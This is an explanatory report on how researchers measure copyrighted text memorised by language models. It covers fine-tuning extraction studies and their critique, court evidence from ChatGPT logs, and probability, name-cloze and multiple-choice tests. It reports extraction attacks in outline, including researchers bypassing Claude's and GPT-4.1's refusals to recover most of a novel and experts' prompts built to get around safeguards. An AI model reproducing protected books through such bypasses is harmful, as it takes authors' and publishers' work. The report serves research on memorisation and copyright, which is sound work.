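In an invented example, a book consists of one 20-word sentence: "The ferry left at noon, and Clara watched the harbour shrink until the lighthouse was a speck on the water." The summary in the prompt is "Clara looked back from the ferry until the lighthouse was a speck." The model produces four outputs.

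| Output | Words shared with the book | Words counted |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry left at noon and nobody waved. | The first six | 6 |
| Clara watched the harbour shrink behind her. | The next five | 5 |
| She stayed until the lighthouse was a speck on the water. | The last nine, but six of these are in the prompt and only three remain | 0 |
| The ferry left at dusk. | Four, which is too few | 0 |

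Eleven of the 20 words are covered, so the score is 55%. The first two matches are next to each other in the book, so they merge into a block of 11 words, although neither output contributed more than six. In the real results, GPT-4o's longest merged block from *The Hunger Games* after further training was 3,761 words, but the longest passage in any single output was 467.

Each model wrote 100 versions of every excerpt, so a match has many opportunities to occur by chance. A book of 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs. If a common five-word phrase has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each output, there is a 26% chance that it appears at least once. For a longer passage with a 1 in a billion chance per output, the chance of at least one appearance is 0.003%. Pooling the outputs therefore inflates short matches far more than long ones.

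### GPT-4o neither refused nor recited

Without further training, GPT-4o scored an average of 7.36% across 81 books. No output matched more than 26 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. Liu and colleagues ran the full comparison only on GPT-4o because of the cost, but they report that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved the same way in preliminary tests.

In the published examples, GPT-4o carried out the task in its own prose rather than refusing. Given a summary of the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, it described an old house that "wears its history like a cloak" and two elderly women "as round as the mysteries that swirl around them". Gaiman's opening is much plainer. The model followed the summary's events in order but used almost none of the book's wording.

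After further training, GPT-4o reproduced 394 consecutive words of *Coraline*, and its coverage of the book rose from 7.9% to 91.9%. The fluent but different answer it gave before that training was therefore misleading, although such an answer is usually the best sign that a model has not memorised a passage.

Across all the books and the three models, the longest matching passage in a single output was more than 460 words. The additional training had not included the test books, and in many cases it had used only another author's work, so it could have taught the models a way of writing but not these sentences. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the match is about 12 times as long as the usual 50-token minimum.

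The further-trained model is not the GPT-4o that the public uses, so the experiment does not show what an ordinary user could get from GPT-4o. But the passages that the further-trained model produced were already stored in the public model's weights before the further training.

### Cooper's objections

In September 2026, Cooper published a detailed critique of the study after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing it in copyright cases. Cooper's main objections are to the coverage score and the claim that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

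One objection is that a minimum match of five words is far too short, since the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The software also splits words at apostrophes, so "don't" counts as two words, and a five-word match can contain fewer than five ordinary words. If a matched phrase occurs six times in the book, all six count as covered, even if the model wrote it only once.

The results for individual books, from GPT-4o after further training, show that the coverage score is a poor guide to the length of the matches.

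| Book | Coverage | Longest passage in one output | Passages of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Client* (John Grisham) | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Homo Deus* (Yuval Noah Harari) | 47.4% | 102 words | 263 |
| *Beach Read* (Emily Henry) | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Americanah* (Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie) | 38.5% | 212 words | 30 |

Grisham's *The Client* and *Homo Deus* have almost the same coverage, but only *Homo Deus* has passages long enough to be good evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o may have memorised parts of *The Client* too, but a score of 47.2% is not enough to show that it did.

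Cooper's next objection is that the prompts may have leaked some of the wording. The summaries were about half as long as the excerpts, followed the same order and sometimes used the same phrases. The software removes phrases of five or more words that appear in the prompt, but not shorter ones. Suppose a novel contains the words "Marta hid the silver key under the stove", and the summary mentions that Marta takes a silver key and hides it under the stove. A competent writer could produce that exact sentence from the summary without having read the novel. The prompt contains no five-word run from it, so all eight words would count as memorised. The risk was greatest for GPT-4o, which was instructed to follow the summary especially closely.

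The study also lacked a negative control, which would have measured both problems. Cooper wanted the researchers to run the whole test on books published after the models' training, with summaries made the same way.

As a control, Liu and colleagues further trained the models on machine-written stories rather than real novels, then tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The conference abstract describes the result as "near-zero extraction", but GPT-4o's coverage was 19.4%, about three times its score of 6.3% without further training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.2% and DeepSeek-V3.1 20.3%. Cooper points out that 19.4% can't be treated as almost nothing in a control if the main results would treat it as a fifth of a memorised book.

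This control doesn't give a false-positive rate either, because the models had probably trained on *The Handmaid's Tale* before the experiment began. Even after training on the artificial stories, Gemini produced a 64-word passage from the novel and DeepSeek a 90-word one, so some of the coverage in this control must be real memorisation. The rest could be common phrases or wording taken from the summaries. The experiment still suggests that training on real prose brings back more memorised text than training on artificial stories.

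Cooper also criticises the paper for not reporting its costs, and estimates that generating GPT-4o's outputs alone cost about $11,500. The resulting fragments were mixed with invented text, and putting them in order would require a copy of the book. These problems are good reason to doubt that anyone would use the method to avoid buying a novel, but they are irrelevant to what the weights contain.

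### What the critique leaves standing

Cooper disputes how much memorisation *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* measured, but not that the longest passages are genuine extraction. A 200-word match, for instance, could not realistically come from rearranging a summary. Cooper also accepts that further training can reveal text a model memorised earlier, and finds it very plausible that such training could uncover large amounts of memorised copyrighted text in leading models.

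Some of the long passages could not have come from the prompt, because the prompt described a different part of the book. In one test, the prompt summarised a scene from Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* in which the butler recalls debating the meaning of dignity with a colleague. DeepSeek wrote its own version of the debate, then reproduced about 150 words from another part of the novel, on how great butlers never step out of their professional role. That passage is also about dignity, but the summary did not describe it.

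Liu and colleagues found that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a part of the book that the prompt had not summarised, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. The models tended to jump to passages on similar subjects, which may help to explain why a prompt about one scene could produce text from another.

### What the later version adds

A later version of the paper breaks down the results by match length, which partly answers Cooper's complaint that readers could not tell how much of the coverage came from very short matches. The breakdown does not include Llama 3.1 405B, so the 92.0% coverage for its base model still combines long and short matches.

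The later version also has two controls for chance overlap. In the first, Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with three unrelated books. On average, only 0.90% of a book's words were in five-word runs that also appeared in the other book. In the second, they compared each book with text that the further-trained models had written when prompted about an unrelated book. The average rose to 11.10%, partly because this comparison used 100 versions of every excerpt, so there was far more text in which a common phrase could appear.

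The main results are well above this level. Coverage averaged 35.24% when the models had trained further on other books by the same author, and 48.54% when they had trained on a different author's. If chance covers a share *c* of the words, and the model has memorised a share *m* and reproduces all of it, then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

and therefore

*m* = (score − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 11.1%, the two averages fall to about 27% and 42%. These rough figures are probably too high, because they still include any wording that came from the summaries. But they suggest that common phrases alone don't explain most of the coverage.

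The control gives less support for treating low scores as evidence of memorisation. Its results had a standard deviation of 4.41 percentage points, so a score of nearly 20% would not be very unusual for an unrelated book. After further training, GPT-4o scored 19.6% on Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach* and 20.1% on Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*, which is weak evidence that it memorised them. The original GPT-4o averaged 7.36%, which is below the level of chance in this control, but the comparison is loose because the original model writes in a different style.

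Neither of the controls tests for leakage. The second compares a book with outputs based on summaries of another book, so its prompts contain none of the first book's names or events, whereas the prompts in the main experiment are full of them.

Liu and colleagues examined leakage separately by measuring how much each summary overlapped with its excerpt. On average, the summaries contained about 20% of the excerpt's content words and 57% of its proper nouns. Summaries that overlapped more did not lead to longer matches, as would be expected if leakage were driving the results. Over more than 73,000 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlation between the length of the longest match and the measures of overlap was between −0.02 and 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

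This is useful evidence about the longest match for each excerpt, but the coverage score also counts all the shorter ones. A few matches of several hundred words can dominate this type of correlation and hide a relationship among matches of five or ten words, which are most likely to come from the prompt.

Books with more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, also tended to have higher average coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.704. This supports memorisation, because models are known to memorise text that recurs often in their training data, and there is no obvious reason for a summary of a famous novel to leak more of its wording than a summary of an obscure one. However, bestsellers may also contain more stock phrases, so the correlation does not rule out other causes.

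Liu and colleagues put more weight on the similarity of the three models. The models' scores for individual books had correlations of at least 0.90, and they covered largely the same words. We would expect this if the companies had trained on the same books. But some of the agreement could also come from leakage, because all three models received the same summaries, and from chance, because each book's common phrases are the same whichever model is writing.

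No one has run the test on unseen books, so the coverage scores can't yet be taken as the share of a book that a model has memorised. The later version does show that chance alone is unlikely to explain the high scores, and the passages from undescribed scenes show that leakage can't explain all of the long matches.

### Earlier results from ChatGPT

An earlier study also suggested that chat models hold text they don't normally produce. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered almost nothing from ChatGPT with their usual tests, but then found that unusual prompts could make it reproduce much more of its training data. They did not alter the weights, so new training could not have put the text there.

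A later version of their work, published in 2025, did use further training. Cooper, one of the researchers, describes how the team trained ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of New York Times articles. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, so the main objection to the coverage score does not apply. The result is also independent evidence that the long passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* were not peculiar to one team's method.

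### Counting only the long passages

The stricter standard can be applied to GPT-4o using the paper's results for individual books. After further training, GPT-4o produced at least one unbroken passage of 37 words or more from 63 of the 81 books. For four of those 63, the longest passage was only 37 to 39 words and might fall short if "don't" were counted as one word. The passages may also include phrases from the prompt, because the software does not remove them from this measure.

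A limit of 100 words makes both problems negligible, and 34 books still pass, including *Life of Pi*, *The Kite Runner* and *Never Let Me Go*. Chat training had left long passages from at least these books in GPT-4o's weights.

The amount of text can shrink greatly under this standard. For Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, GPT-4o's coverage was 40.4%, but it produced only seven distinct passages of more than 20 words, the longest of which was 38 words. Together they total at most 266 words, less than 1% of the novel. This count excludes passages that appeared in response to a summary of a different scene, but even the longest merged block was only 61 words. *A Game of Thrones* is at the other extreme, with 1,256 passages of more than 20 words, the longest being 444 words.

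The result is inconclusive for the 18 books from which GPT-4o produced no long passage. GPT-4o may never have memorised them, chat training may have removed them, or the further training may not have been enough to bring them back. GPT-4o's longest match from one of these books, Ted Chiang's story collection *Exhalation*, was 19 words. After similar training, Gemini produced 136 words in a row from the same book.

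## How much protected text do deployed models still reproduce?

In 2025 a determined tester could still get most of a famous novel out of some commercial chat models. Ordinary ChatGPT users seem to have received copied passages very rarely, judging by the conversations OpenAI has had to disclose in court. Most of those passages were no longer than a few dozen words.

### What a determined tester can obtain

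Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Eleven of the books are under copyright in the United States, including *1984*, *The Hobbit* and *Catch-22*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The researchers did not train the models further, so they were testing the versions that the companies sold.

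A model that recites a whole book will make small slips, and a test that demanded a perfect copy would score it at zero. The team therefore used a measure called near-verbatim recall:

recall = words of the book in long near-verbatim blocks ÷ all words in the book

Software looks for runs of words that the book and the output share, in the same order. It joins runs that are only a few words apart and drops short fragments. It then keeps only blocks with at least 100 matching words, and it never counts the words that differ.

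Suppose a model gets 60 words of a novel right, the next three wrong and another 70 right. The software joins the two runs and counts 130 words. If the model instead quotes 90 words perfectly with invented text on either side, the software counts none of them.

This standard is much stricter than the five-word matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* and nearly three times the usual 50-token minimum. The measure also misses passages the model reproduces in the wrong order and counts a repeated passage only once, so it is more likely to understate extraction than to exaggerate it.

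As a negative control, the team used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published digitally on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening. This is reassuring, but one book can't establish a false-positive rate, and the test stopped at the opening, so there was no long output to score. The 100-word minimum is better protection against false positives.

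All four models failed in the same way with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel they may well have trained on, since Books3 contains a copy.

### From most of a novel to almost nothing

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After researchers bypassed their safeguards, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. The longest block Gemini reproduced was 9,070 words, about 30 pages of a typical novel.

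These are the most striking results, though most runs recovered 10% of the book or less. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, but two of those were the public-domain ones. The other two were *Harry Potter* and *1984*.

A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of *Harry Potter*, or about 3,200 words, and Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

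GPT-4.1's score is also a poor guide to what it had memorised, because it reproduced text only from the first chapter and then refused to continue. It sometimes complied with a request it had earlier declined. It scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because it wrote its own version of the opening, with the same characters and events but no matching passage long enough to count.

The figures show what was possible under favourable conditions. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and they mainly report the best run for each book and model. A typical book would probably score much lower. The settings also differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

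Cost limits the practical use of such a copy, at least for some models. Generating the *Harry Potter* text cost about $120 with Claude, far more than the book costs in a shop. Gemini's version cost $2.44, although about a quarter of the novel was missing or too inaccurate to count.

The team told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems.

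### What ordinary users receive

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from the New York copyright cases against OpenAI, where the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI had proposed to search for the relevant conversations itself. The judges rejected this, so the publishers' experts could run their own searches.

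OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI cited the figure in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September to ask for a ruling without a trial. It cited the figure again on 23 October in its reply to the publishers' own motion, as summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

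In the parallel case brought by authors, OpenAI's memorandum of the same title (2026) reports that a search of the same conversations for 212 books found 14 reproductions. The table also includes the rates found by the other side's experts, as OpenAI reports them.

| Who searched | For what | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All the publishers' articles | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
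| Experts for the New York Times and the Daily News group | Their articles | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Expert for Ziff Davis, owner of CNET and PCMag | Its articles | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | Its articles | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| Expert for The Intercept | Its articles | 0.000002% | 50 million |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |
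| The authors' side | Their books | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

The publishers' figures are therefore no higher than OpenAI's. The differences between publishers are weak evidence of how well the models had memorised each one's work, because the publishers own very different numbers of articles. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

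The reproductions were also short. OpenAI puts the longest verbatim passages from news articles at 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 passages from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

OpenAI adds that none of the 14 exceeded 0.017% of a book. This is hard to reconcile with the 122-word passage, since 122 words exceeds that share of any book shorter than about 700,000 words. The percentage may be a mistake or count only part of the passage.

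### What counted as a reproduction

OpenAI's account of the news search gives no minimum length, but many of the passages would fall short of the usual minimum of about 37 words. The experts therefore counted shorter passages than researchers usually do, and still found very little. However, the news search counted only verbatim copies, while the book search also counted near-verbatim ones, so the news search could have missed lightly altered passages.

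A match in a conversation also does not prove that the model had memorised the text. ChatGPT can look up web pages, and users can paste in articles, so the words may have come from either source. The searches measure how often users received protected text, not extraction of memorised text.

The sample probably covers a long period. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and the smaller sample was meant to represent ChatGPT's output as a whole. During those two years the models largely stopped reciting books on request, and OpenAI writes that it kept improving its refusal training throughout 2023 and 2024. The 24 reproductions therefore come from a mix of models with weaker and stronger safeguards, and the rate for any one model could be well above or below the average.

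### Why the publishers dispute the sample

The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the judge in July to bar OpenAI from relying on any of the 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and that deletions and processing errors led it to replace about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample. The motion was still pending when both sides filed their arguments in September.

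The replacements alone are unlikely to change the conclusion that reproduction is rare. If the two million missing conversations had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, they would have added about 27 reproductions, raising the total for the full sample from 24 to about 51. The rate would still be only one in 390,000 conversations.

The wider deletions are harder to assess because they included conversations that users had deleted themselves or chosen not to save, and those users may have asked for different things. Nobody can determine from the surviving conversations how often the deleted ones contained copied text.

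Redactions are another possible source of error. OpenAI first supplied the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the judge called "unusable". It then supplied a version with fewer in January 2026, but the News Plaintiffs say that even this version hides some of their names and web addresses. A redaction in the middle of a copied paragraph could also break up a match and make the copied passage look shorter than it was.

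The publishers also argue that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages. If so, the sample could understate how much of their text users received, though this would matter much less for measuring memorisation.

The authors also dispute OpenAI's account. OpenAI writes that the authors have admitted ChatGPT doesn't provide even excerpts of their books. But in Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the authors assert that the models reproduce their copyrighted material to end users. The 14 passages that OpenAI's expert found show that this happened at least occasionally.

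### When the experts tried to force it

Both sides in the lawsuits also ran tests, which fall between ordinary use and an all-out attempt to extract a book. OpenAI's expert sent prompts on 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproductions in more than 68,000 replies. The expert then tried 19 articles with more than 9,400 prompts designed to get around the safeguards, and obtained an average of 2.3% of their text.

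Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI reports that the experts obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

OpenAI presents these percentages as evidence that its models reproduce very little. But the publishers are suing over millions of articles, and 2.6% of the Times's six million alone would be more than 150,000. The percentages also depend on which articles are chosen. More than 95% of the Times articles date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two thirds from before 1981, so many of them have probably never circulated widely online.

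The authors' expert mostly used continuation probes. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest passage reproduced was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the novel, but it is also about 50 times the usual minimum for claiming extraction. GPT-4.1 had scored zero on the same book in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. The lawsuit covers other OpenAI models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to generalise from one model's score to all of a company's models.

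### Why both sets of figures can be true

A figure of 76.8% and one of 0.00012% look contradictory only if they measure the same thing. The first is the share of one book that came out when someone set out to extract it. The second is the share of all conversations that contained a copied passage, and it includes people asking for recipes, computer code and help with homework. It depends on two quantities:

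share of conversations with copied text = share that ask for it × share of those requests that succeed

Finding 24 reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations doesn't show how well the safeguards work when somebody wants the text, because that also depends on how many conversations included a request for it. If one in 100,000 included a request for one of the publishers' passages, the sample would contain 200 requests, and 12% of them would have succeeded. If one in 1,000 did, it would contain 20,000 requests, and only 0.12% would have succeeded.

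There is some evidence that copying is rare partly because few people ask ChatGPT to recite a book. The court also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the 20 million, these probably make up the 108 million conversations in which the authors' side found 31 reproductions. If the filter were the main reason for the low rate, the older conversations should have contained much more copying. Instead, the rate the authors' side found across the whole collection was less than half the rate OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million. This evidence is weak, because the two sides may have counted differently.

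The texts also differ. Ahmed and colleagues looked for some of the world's most widely copied novels, which models are especially likely to memorise, while the publishers' experts looked for millions of news articles, most of them decades old.

Even a very low rate can produce many reproductions at ChatGPT's scale. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI has stored tens of billions of conversations in compressed form. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions from these publishers' articles, most of them probably no longer than a sentence or two. It is for the court to decide how much such numbers should count legally, and it had not ruled on the motions by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

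Both sets of figures also omit models released in 2026. The lawsuits cover OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and Ahmed and colleagues tested four models from 2025.

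## Which tests still work when a model will not quote?

A refusal spoils a test only if the test needs the model to write out the text. The most reliable alternative is to calculate how probable the model finds a passage, which requires access to its token probabilities. For closed chat models, testers can ask for something much shorter than a quotation, such as a missing name or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Models rarely refuse these requests, but the results are weaker evidence because a model can answer correctly without having memorised the text.

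### Calculating the probability of a passage

The tester runs a known passage through the model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get the chance that the model would write exactly that passage.

Suppose the context is "The lighthouse keeper", the next five words are "locked the door and slept", and each word is one token. The table compares a model that has memorised the sentence with one that has never seen it.

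| Next token | Sentence memorised | Sentence never seen |
|---|---|---|
| locked | 90% | 2% |
| the | 95% | 60% |
| door | 80% | 30% |
| and | 90% | 25% |
| slept | 70% | 1% |
| All five | 43% | 0.0009% |

The model that memorised the sentence would write it in about two in five attempts, and the other model in about one in 110,000. The gap is much wider over the usual 50 tokens.

When software supplies every token and measures the probability the model assigns to each, the model never writes a reply, so it can't refuse and there is no output to filter. Refusal training could still lower these probabilities, since it changes the weights, so it is best to test the base model. Cooper and colleagues, in their 2025 study of open-weight models, tested only models that continue text, not chat models.

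One test calculates the probability that a model assigns to 50 tokens of a book given the 50 before them, and repeats this every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. A stretch counts as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. The book's coverage score is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable stretch.

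The team ran this test on 200 books and 14 models. Most models had memorised hardly anything from most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, though the rate varied enormously between books.

| Book | Coverage in Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
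| *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time made up 43% of *Harry Potter*. The share depended on how a model was trained as well as how famous the book was. For two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, such passages made up only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*.

A low score doesn't rule out memorisation. Coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800.

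A high score is much more conclusive, because the study had good negative controls. It tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most probable passage had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

Another control used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised them from other sources. The test can therefore prove that a model has memorised a passage, but not which copy it learned from.

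Counting only exact matches also misses passages that a model would reproduce with a small change. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact text, but at least a 35.8% chance of writing that text or one of two close variants.

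Adding up the probabilities of every variant is impossible, since changing two tokens out of 50 allows more than a trillion combinations. The method keeps the 20 most probable continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. The total is a minimum for the true probability. On Wikipedia passages, the method raised the measured share that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%.

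### Why closed services rule this out

The calculation needs the probability of every token in a passage that the tester chooses. Companies that run closed chat models usually hide these probabilities. Some services return a few, but only for the tokens the model writes itself, so when the model refuses to quote, the tester gets probabilities for the refusal instead of the passage.

Without probabilities, a tester has to keep asking and count how often the passage appears. If the model produces it with probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *M* attempts is

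(1 − *p*)^*M*

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.1%, the threshold in the 2025 study, it takes about 3,000. A refusal or a filter can block any of these attempts, so a low compliance rate distorts this test as much as any other test that asks the model to continue a passage.

### Filling in a missing name

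Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) tested closed models without asking them to quote a passage. In *Speak, Memory*, they replaced a character's name with a blank and asked the model to fill it in, a test known as a name cloze. Existing fill-in-the-blank tests of reading comprehension had clues to the answer in the surrounding text, but Chang and colleagues chose passages of 40 to 60 tokens in which the only name was the one they removed.

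In one example, from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator goes through her interview questions and silently curses someone for not giving her a brief biography. Nothing in the passage identifies that person, but GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate". One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got none of the names right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have been right 0.6% of the time.

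The team tested 571 works of fiction, with 100 passages from each, for about $400. The table shows the share of names the two OpenAI models got right for some of the best-known books.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 51% | 20% |
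| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |

GPT-4 scored far lower on most books. It averaged 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the US and UK.

An older Google model, BERT, provided a useful check. It scored close to zero on almost every book but got 13% of the names right in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT had trained on a public dataset called BookCorpus, supposedly made up of free books by unpublished authors. The researchers looked through the dataset and found the novel in it.

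This test is unlikely to trigger safeguards. The answer is one word, which is too short for a filter that looks for long matches, and giving a character's name doesn't reproduce protected text. A model could still decline to answer.

The test is harder to interpret for famous books. Chang and colleagues searched the web for phrases from each book and found that GPT-4 scored higher on books whose phrases appeared more often. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Many of the copyrighted phrases turned up in reader reviews, study guides and online flashcards, so a good score may come from widely shared excerpts rather than from the book itself.

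When both models answered wrongly, they tended to guess names from books they had memorised, so they could sometimes name a famous character correctly without recognising the passage. A model trained on detailed study guides might also recognise a scene without having memorised its wording. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is familiar with a book, but much weaker evidence that it could recite a page.

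### Picking the real passage out of four

A multiple-choice test measures memory of the wording more directly. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed models a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and asked which was the original. The paraphrases keep the meaning but change the words, so knowing the plot doesn't help.

Models tend to choose answers in certain positions, such as the first, whatever the question. To cancel this out, DE-COP presents the four options in all 24 orders, so a book with 30 passages produces 720 answers. The tester compares the share of correct answers with the share for books published after the model's training. If the model does much better on the older book, it was probably trained on that text.

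The researchers compared DE-COP with other tests on older books that the models had probably trained on.

| Test | ChatGPT | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation probe, 32 tokens supplied | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Continuation probe, 50 tokens supplied | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Name cloze, adapted for these passages | 31.1% | 38.7% |
| DE-COP | 72.0% | 73.4% |

Comparing these percentages directly overstates DE-COP's advantage, because random guessing scores 25% on a four-option question but close to zero on a continuation probe. A correct continuation is also much stronger evidence of memorisation than a correct multiple-choice answer. Still, DE-COP found a clear signal in models that almost never continued the same passages.

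Ten people who took the test averaged 34%, only a little better than guessing. They did better on the newer books, while the models did better on the older ones. This suggests that the paraphrases of older books weren't easier to spot. But some participants were not native English speakers and may have struggled with older prose.

Claude separated older from newer books less well on the quiz when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases than when another version of Claude did. The quiz may partly measure the ability to recognise machine-written text.

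### GPT-4o and the O'Reilly books

Rosenblat and colleagues used DE-COP to test whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled books. They split 34 programming and business books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher founded by one of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, into 13,962 paragraphs. The publisher makes the first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four free, and the researchers treated the rest as non-public.

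Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases. The settings limited the OpenAI models to answering A, B, C or D, so they could not refuse.

The study's main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which shows how well a score separates two groups. Here the groups are books published before the model's training cutoff and books published after it. Each book's score is its average share of correct answers. Then, counting a tie as half,

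AUROC = pairs in which the older book scores higher ÷ all pairs of an older and a newer book

A model that had seen none of the books should score about 50%. A score of 100% would mean that every older book ranked above every newer one. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Non-public text | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% (60–96%) | 64% (36–93%) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56% (28–83%) | 55% (20–84%) |
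| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% (28–77%) | 64% (39–86%) |

Only GPT-4o's result for non-public text is clearly better than chance. The intervals are wide because there were few books. GPT-4o's score of 82% comes from comparing 19 older books with five newer ones, and means that the older book ranked higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs. Each newer book appears in 19 of those pairs, so a single unusual one could move the score by up to 20 percentage points.

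The intervals also overlap, so the study can't firmly establish that GPT-4o recognised more of the paywalled text than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The same is true of the surprising result that GPT-4o recognised non-public text better than free text. Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that the free samples may be less memorable because many are formulaic chapter introductions.

A more basic concern is that the books' dates could bias the test. Older and newer books differ in their subjects and vocabulary, and a model might find familiar language easier to identify even if it had never seen the book. To check for this, the researchers gave the same test to GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff. If the difference in dates were enough to produce a high score, Mini should have had one too, but it scored only 56%.

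This check is useful but not decisive, because Mini may have been too weak to exploit the differences. On books published after training, Mini picked the original 57% of the time and GPT-4o picked it 78% of the time, so GPT-4o could often recognise human writing without having seen the text. A high quiz score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on newer books, and that comparison will become harder as models approach 100% on books they have never seen.

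Even if GPT-4o was trained on the text, the study can't show how OpenAI got it. All the books were in LibGen, a pirated collection, but users may also have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT.

Another test gave a different impression of GPT-4o. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a text, collected many continuations and measured how much these overlapped with the real text, without requiring a long match. Newer OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, were harder to test this way than older ones, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of better privacy protection.

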